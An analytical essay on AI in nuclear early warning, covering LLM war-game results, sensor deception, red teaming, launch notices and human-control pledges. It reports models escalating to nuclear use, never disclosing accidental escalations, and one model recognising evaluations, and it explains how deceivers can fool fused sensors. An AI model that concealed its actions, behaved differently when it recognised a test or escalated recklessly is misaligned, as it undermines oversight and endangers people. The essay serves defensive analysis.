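Each accident raised an action by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended. Accidents happened on 46 turns. No model ever told its opponent about one, and opponents treated them as deliberate. By a rough count from Payne's totals, a model's action exceeded what it had announced by at least 50 points about 105 times, so accidents could explain up to four in ten of those cases. Models that never considered an accident overlooked a common explanation for these gaps.

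In the scenario closest to a warning problem, each model was told that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Claude opened one of these games by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that another part of its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, with significant gaps. In a different game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. The warning was written into the prompt, and the models had no sensor data or original reports to check. Such a role-play can test whether a model questions an alarming briefing, but not whether it could tell a real attack from a false one.

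The game also rewarded escalation, since the side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory. The models' frequent escalation, the game's best-known result, may therefore mean only that they played the game well. Reports also describe this result differently. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the same figure to threats. Payne gives 95 per cent both for games with tactical nuclear use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

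Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace these three. The same companies have since replaced them with GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported a score of 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Such progress may well improve forecasts, but a reasoning test cannot show how a model would interpret an opponent's restraint. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a war game may respond to it differently than it would to a real report.

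### Whether the deceiver or the detector gains more

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that artificial intelligence may help the deceiver more than the detector. He is responding to strategists who feared that it would expose hidden submarines and mobile missiles by searching masses of sensor data. Geist argues that the same technology could plan and coordinate decoys and false signals to mislead the searcher's software. He and Marjory Blumenthal have called such systems "fog-of-war machines".

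This would help deterrence in some ways, because a country that can hide its missiles has less reason to fire them early, but it would harm warning.

The opposing argument is that a deceiver must fool every sensor at once, and computers can compare sensors quickly enough to notice any disagreement. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*. They photographed scale models of camouflaged vehicles with a heat camera and two cameras that measure different properties of reflected light. The heat camera could miss metal tanks because bare metal gives off little heat radiation, but the other cameras could still detect them.

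The best single camera scored 77.2 out of 100. Software that analysed each camera's pictures separately and then compared the results scored 82.7. It found 70 per cent of the vehicles instead of 62 per cent, though slightly more of its detections were false. Three methods that merged the data at an earlier stage did no better than the best single camera. Without a step that corrected for differences in scale between the cameras, the score fell to 26. More sensors help only if the software combines them well. The test used camouflaged vehicles and did not include attempts to make all three cameras detect a tank that was not there.

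How much extra sensors help also depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a deceiver has a 20 per cent chance of fooling each of three independent sensors, whether he wants to hide an attack or fake one.

| Rule for giving a warning | Chance that he can invent an attack | Chance that he can hide an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reports an attack | 49% | 1% |
| At least two sensors report an attack | 10% | 10% |
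| All three sensors report an attack | 1% | 49% |

With one sensor, each kind of deception would have a 20 per cent chance of success. A majority rule halves both chances, while each of the other two rules makes one kind of deception much harder and the other much easier. None of these figures holds if the deceiver can alter the data after the three streams are combined.

Geist's argument is most persuasive for strategic warning, where much of the evidence consists of documents, messages and exercises. Artificial intelligence makes such material easier to fake. The case for more sensors is stronger when the deceiver must imitate something physical. A false memo about an armoured division is easy to produce, but faking the division itself on heat cameras and radar requires putting something in the field that looks right on both.

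## Proposals for automated warning and the evidence for each

### Separate verdicts for each sensor

The simplest safeguard against a misleading fused score is for the software to assess each sensor's data separately and show officers both results, as Richter and Tom hope China does. The best evidence for this approach is that American officers recognized the warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false by checking the individual sensors.

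Requiring separate verdicts means missing more attacks, because two faint detections can together be strong evidence even if neither is convincing alone. In an invented example, two independent sensors each have a d′ of 4. One rule adds their scores, and the other gives a warning only if each sensor passes its own threshold. Both rules give one false alarm in 10,000 checks.

| Outcome | Scores added together | Each sensor must pass its own threshold |
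|---|---|---|
| Sensors miss a real attack | 3% | 9% |
| Noise causes a false alarm | 1 in 10,000 checks | 1 in 10,000 checks |
| Intruder who controls one channel fakes an attack | Every time | 1 time in 100 |

The intruder can hide a real attack under either rule by writing a very low score, but officers who see both sensors' results will at least notice that they conflict. The extra misses are acceptable where a warning could lead to a nuclear launch. Adding the scores is probably better for troops who only need to take cover from short-range missiles.

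A deceiver would adapt by attacking the screen or the communication line where the two verdicts come together. Training both algorithms on the same simulated attacks might also help the deceiver, because the algorithms may then share blind spots even though their sensors rely on different physics.

### A traceable source for every item

Strategic warning needs a different safeguard, because much of its evidence is written. Each report could include a record of where the information first appeared, who passed it on and what prompted the search for it. Software could then count the separate origins of a claim instead of the number of reports that repeat it.

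Shanahan (2025), a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, asks for a limited version of this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He warns that text a chatbot produced for another purpose can enter nuclear planning without a label, and leaders might then not know that AI had influenced their view of the enemy.

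The evidence for tracing sources is historical. Anyone who read a record of each report's origins would have learned sooner that some KGB reports came from the British press and that the 2026 report on the Chinese ship's cargo came from a chatbot.

The main drawback is the risk to secrecy. Agencies hide their sources to protect them, and an enemy who stole a complete record of origins could identify them all. An agency could instead give each source a permanent code number, so that readers could tell when two reports shared an origin without learning what it was.

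Code numbers would not reveal that one enemy officer was writing the reports of three agents, because each agent would have a separate number. The record shows where a report entered the system, and a patient deceiver will arrange for his story to enter in several places.

### Testing by people who try to deceive the system

A red team is a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends that red teams attack nuclear command software and its users together. It also recommends tests in which operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Experiments support such tests, since a thirty-second limit made people worse at correcting a chatbot's wrong answers.

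However, the memo proposes simulating "known attacks", which is too easy a test. The radar-image defence that did so well against altered pictures was tested only on attacks that predated it. A better red team would know how the system works and change its method after every failed attack.

If a team made 300 independent attempts to deceive a warning system and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That upper limit would apply only to the kinds of deception the team had tried. A real enemy would choose whichever kind worked best and would probably save it for a crisis.

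Testing can cause a false alarm, as it did in November 1979, when simulated data reached NORAD's live screens. A separate test facility reduces that danger but may differ from the real system in ways that affect the results. The results must stay secret because a list of successful deceptions would help an enemy, so outsiders cannot check a government's claim that its system passed.

### Displays that show doubt and missing data

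In 1988 the psychologist Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed alarms that indicate how likely a danger is, instead of simply sounding or staying silent. A missile-warning display could do the same, and could also show why a sensor has reported nothing.

Whether a lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack depends on why the radar has detected nothing. Suppose a radar detects 95 per cent of the missiles that come within its view. If missiles should already be in view and the radar has found none, the odds of an attack fall about twentyfold. If the missiles would still be below the horizon, or the radar is under repair, the lack of a detection is not evidence either way. When Petrov received the satellite report in 1983, Soviet radars could not yet have confirmed or refuted it. A screen that showed only "no radar detection" would have encouraged him to conclude, correctly, that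 the alarm was false, but on the basis of something that was not evidence.

Experiments only moderately support these displays, since access to the underlying data helped people more than an aid's confidence estimate did. More detail also takes longer to read. A short list of sensors, each marked "detects", "should detect but does not" or "cannot see", would probably be more useful to a crew than a long set of probabilities.

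A deceiver can exploit a display that shows gaps in sensor data. He can jam or blind several sensors to fill the screen with gaps, a form of ambiguity-increasing deception. He can also cause small gaps for months until the crew regards them as routine. The display should therefore record when each gap began and how often similar ones have occurred.

### Fail-safe reviews and a risk framework

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. These are independent, periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems to guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and Congress required another in 2021.

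The Initiative argues that artificial intelligence undermines three things earlier reviewers could take for granted: that equipment mostly behaved as designed, that engineers could test it adequately, and that people made the important judgments. Artificial intelligence now supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it may affect a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear command system.

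Outsiders can find problems that nobody inside was responsible for finding, as Hart and Goldwater did with NORAD's uncounted computer errors and the Defense Department's inspector general did with the warning radars. Reviewers could look for the same kind of gap with AI by asking who is responsible for each model and who counts its errors.

Reviewers need time and security clearances, and their report would be valuable to a spy. A review also covers the system only as it was at the time, so if engineers retrain a model soon afterwards, the review no longer describes the software in use. An intruder who knew the schedule could wait until the reviewers had left.

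The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes an internal government risk framework that would cover new software before installation. It focuses on confident but false model output, overreliance on the model, and attacks on the software or its training data. Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the framework together. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it.

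This division of work uses the right expertise, but Strategic Command would be helping to judge systems that it wants to use. The memo also explains what to measure but not how many false alarms or successful deceptions should disqualify a system. Either proposal would be weaker alone, since an independent review happens too rarely to control a model that changes every few months, and an internal framework needs an outsider to check how honestly officials apply it.

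### Advance notice of launches

Advance notice of a rocket launch can explain a real plume and radar track, which better sensors cannot do. On 11 August 2026 the United States and 40 other governments asked all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles or space rockets (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). The notice should give the rocket's general class, launch window, launch area and planned direction.

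The statement followed a test on 6 July, when a Chinese submarine launched what appeared to be a ballistic missile towards the Pacific, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), a commentary on the statement, reports that Australia, Japan and New Zealand received advance notice. The US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours ahead and lacked detail. China's ambassador called the joint statement "political" and replied that his country's notices were voluntary.

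Countries already have several agreements for notifying each other of missile launches. The Hague Code of Conduct, which covers missile transparency, has 145 members, but China is not one of them and the code sets no clear deadline for giving notice. The United States and Russia have had their own agreement since 1988. Russia and China have a separate one, and so do India and Pakistan.

The 1995 Norwegian rocket is the best evidence for launch notices, but it also shows how they fail, because Norway's letter never reached the radar crews. A notice is useful only if it appears on the screens of the people who see the launch, and 24 hours is little time for a paper notice to pass between ministries.

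Better compliance would also make a missing notice stronger evidence of an attack. If countries announce half of all peaceful launches, and attackers never announce theirs, the absence of a notice doubles the odds that a launch is an attack. If countries announce 99 per cent, its absence multiplies the odds by 100. A lost message would then be more alarming than it was in 1995, and so would a spoofed launch. Crews would need a quick way to ask whether somebody had forgotten to send a notice.

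Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) describes two agreements that could help with this. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither agreement is yet known to connect the officers who watch for missiles.

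An attacker could also announce a test to cover a real strike, much as the Soviet Union announced exercises before it invaded Czechoslovakia. Crews can limit this danger by treating only the launch described in the notice as a test. If the notice covers one missile flying towards an empty stretch of ocean, crews should assess a second missile, or a missile on a different course, as if there had been no notice.

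### Promises of human control

Governments have found it easier to agree on who should make a nuclear decision than on what information that person should see. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

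Two months earlier, however, China had declined to sign the final text of a summit on military AI. The text, which was not binding, said that people should make the key decisions on nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). At a similar summit in 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration, and only 35 of the 85 countries present did, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

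Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

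Bessent's version covers more weapons than the 2024 statement but may require less of the person. An officer who approves whatever the software recommends is "involved" in the launch but has little control over it. The 2024 wording is firmer but applies only to the final decision. Britain, France and the United States went further in a 2022 paper submitted to the United Nations, promising human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. Shanahan points out that an early draft of an American declaration on military AI contained similar language. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

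The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that leaders' control means much if they depend on a machine's assessments, or if they need the machine to keep pace with events it has sped up. This objection is largely right. In the earlier invented example, a false alarm from a common cause reaches an officer about once every 114 years. If he rejects nine out of ten such alarms on independent grounds, one gets past him about every 1,100 years. If he behaves like the pilots who shut down healthy engines because of a false fire message, he adds almost no protection. His protection depends on what he can check and how long he has to check it.

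Human control has some value even when information is poor. A president knows things that sensors don't report, such as whether the other leader is on a state visit, and can decide to wait even when nothing in the warning data justifies it. But relying on leaders' judgment also makes them a target. Shanahan expects opponents to try to influence them with fabricated recordings of officials and tailored disinformation, and human control offers no protection if leaders believe the deception.

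Other countries also cannot check these promises. An inspector could confirm that a launch console has a seat for an operator, but could not easily confirm that the software will wait for the operator. The promises are therefore signals in Jervis's sense, not indices. They are worth having, mainly because officials in each country can cite them when arguing against removing people from the process.

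### The case for artificial intelligence in warning

Supporters of artificial intelligence argue that it could make nuclear war by mistake less likely. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, the technology would process large volumes of satellite, radar and other data faster, giving leaders more time. Shanahan, who thinks the risks of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits, accepts that better early warning and more consistent tracking could be stabilising.

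The argument is strongest for natural false alarms. Satellites have recorded sunlight on clouds for decades, so engineers have many examples for training and testing a filter. A good filter might have rejected the reflections that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983. Software could also reliably compare every launch with published notices, which would have helped in 1995.

Software can give a president more time only by shortening the work of assessing data and preparing a briefing. It cannot make a missile visible before its launch or bring it above a radar's horizon sooner. If software cut that work from five minutes to one, a president who now has less than ten minutes to decide would gain four, which is a large improvement. That time could be lost again if military planners added more launch options to the briefing or an opponent moved its submarines closer.

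Software might add far more time in strategic warning, where a few extra days would matter more than extra minutes. But it would have to predict decisions from evidence that an enemy can easily fake, and there is still little public evidence that it succeeds.

A filter would also give officers less practice at rejecting false alarms. If software had dismissed nine-tenths of the 78 possible threats to North America that officers discussed in 1979, they would have practised on about eight. Commanders could restore some of that practice by showing crews the rejected alarms afterwards or by mixing them into exercises.

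One way to keep much of the benefit is to let software cast doubt on an alarm but never strengthen one. It could flag that a detection resembles glare or that a launch matches a notice, but only separate sensors and people could supply evidence of an attack. An enemy who fooled the software could use it to hide a real attack but not to fake one. This tradeoff suits a country whose forces would survive a first strike, but not one that depends on launching before the warheads arrive.

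In a 2019 article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs" nuclear forces. Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea within weeks.

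Lowther and McGiffin were right that an enemy who could kill the leadership quickly might hope to prevent retaliation, and an automatic response would reduce that hope. But if their system fired on the report of an attack, there would be no chance to catch a false alarm after the sensors had produced it. At a rate of one false alarm from a common cause every 114 years, the chance of at least one in 50 years is about 35 per cent, and each would start a nuclear war. Even the Soviet Dead Hand waited for signs of nuclear explosions and left the last step to an officer.

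### Two ways to need less certainty

All these proposals are meant to improve the evidence or the people who judge it. A government can also arrange its forces so that it needs less certainty.

Copple argues that the Pentagon should stop making plans that depend on unambiguous warning. Many officials in Washington below the most senior ranks assume such warning will always arrive in time for final preparations. Copple wants planners to rely on ambiguous warning and judge it by an adversary's military posture and readiness to start a war. Pearl Harbor and October 1973 support this advice.

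Copple does not set out how a government should respond to ambiguous warning, but the threshold rule favours small steps even when an attack is unlikely. A government could move ammunition forward, cancel leave or call up a few specialised units, and reverse these measures if the danger passed. These would have suited Israel in 1973 better than a plan that relied on one large mobilisation.

An opponent can exploit this policy by repeatedly massing troops until the defender runs out of money or patience. The defender therefore needs steps that it can repeat for years. It may do better to keep more troops near the border permanently, because deception cannot undo that.

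Early steps are more dangerous with nuclear weapons because the other side may be unable to tell a precaution from preparation for a first strike. A neighbour can usually wait and see when reservists arm themselves and dig trenches, but if bombers disperse and submarines hurry to sea, it may fear losing its own missiles within half an hour. Perroots helped to avoid that risk in November 1983 by advising against an American alert. If each nuclear alert had a 1 per cent chance of setting off a war, ten alerts would carry a risk of almost 10 per cent.

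Alerts can also remove safeguards, such as the second release action that American theatre-warning units may drop in a crisis. The last step in a graduated nuclear response is irreversible, however gradual the earlier ones were. Some steps remain safe, such as calling the other government, adding experienced staff to the warning centres or checking the radars, because they improve the evidence without making a launch easier.

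The alternative for nuclear forces is to be able to ride out an attack. A country with enough submarines or mobile missiles, and with leaders and communications that will survive, can wait until warheads have exploded before deciding what to do. For a launch decision, the harm from a miss in the threshold rule is mainly the loss of the country's silo missiles. If the surviving forces can still retaliate, that loss is small compared with the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, so no plausible alarm would justify launching.

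This approach protects against deception better than any display or algorithm. A spoofed attack would cause fear and perhaps an alert, but within half an hour it would be obvious that no warheads had landed. An enemy would instead have to undermine the forces' ability to survive a strike. Shanahan warns that AI able to track submarines or mobile launchers reliably would weaken confidence in retaliation and tempt countries to strike first. Geist's argument that AI will also help forces hide is somewhat reassuring, but it has had little public testing at sea.

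The approach is expensive, and it asks a president to accept that the first wave will land. Chambers and colleagues would still keep the option to launch on warning as a deterrent. A country could formally keep that option while making sure it never needs to use it. The important change is to the forces and communications, which determine whether a leader can wait instead of launching on warning.

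### What would justify trust

It is more useful for an operator to ask how strongly an alarm should change a decision than whether to trust the warning system in general. The answer depends on how rare false alarms are compared with attacks. The table below uses the earlier invented base rate of one attack every 1,100 years and assumes that the system detects nearly all attacks. The last column shows how long the system would have to run without a false alarm to establish the required false-alarm rate with 95 per cent confidence.

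| Chance of attack, given an alarm | Highest acceptable rate of false alarms | Running time without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | One every 12 years | 35 years |
| 50% | One every 1,100 years | 3,400 years |
| 90% | One every 10,000 years | 31,000 years |

A 1 per cent chance is enough reason to wake a commander and compare the sensors. Engineers could plausibly show that a system meets this standard by running its software on several decades of recorded satellite and radar data that were not used to train it. No operating record could justify the 90 per cent figure. Designers could claim it only by multiplying the error rates of separate sensors, which requires proof that the sensors share no cause of failure.

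In a crisis that made an attack a thousand times more likely, 31 years without a false alarm would be enough for 90 per cent. But all 31 would have to be years of crisis, because calm years do not show how often anyone would spoof the system during a crisis.

To go beyond the first row, an operator would need evidence about the particular alarm. He would need to see that infrared and radar had each detected the missiles, that the two data streams had not passed through the same computer, and that no launch notice explained them. He would also want a source outside the warning system, such as a report of an explosion. Before his shift, he should see how many times a red team tried to fool the system, by what methods, and how often the attempts succeeded. Those results, like the years without a false alarm, apply only to the software version that produced them, so the display should also show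 the date of the last update.
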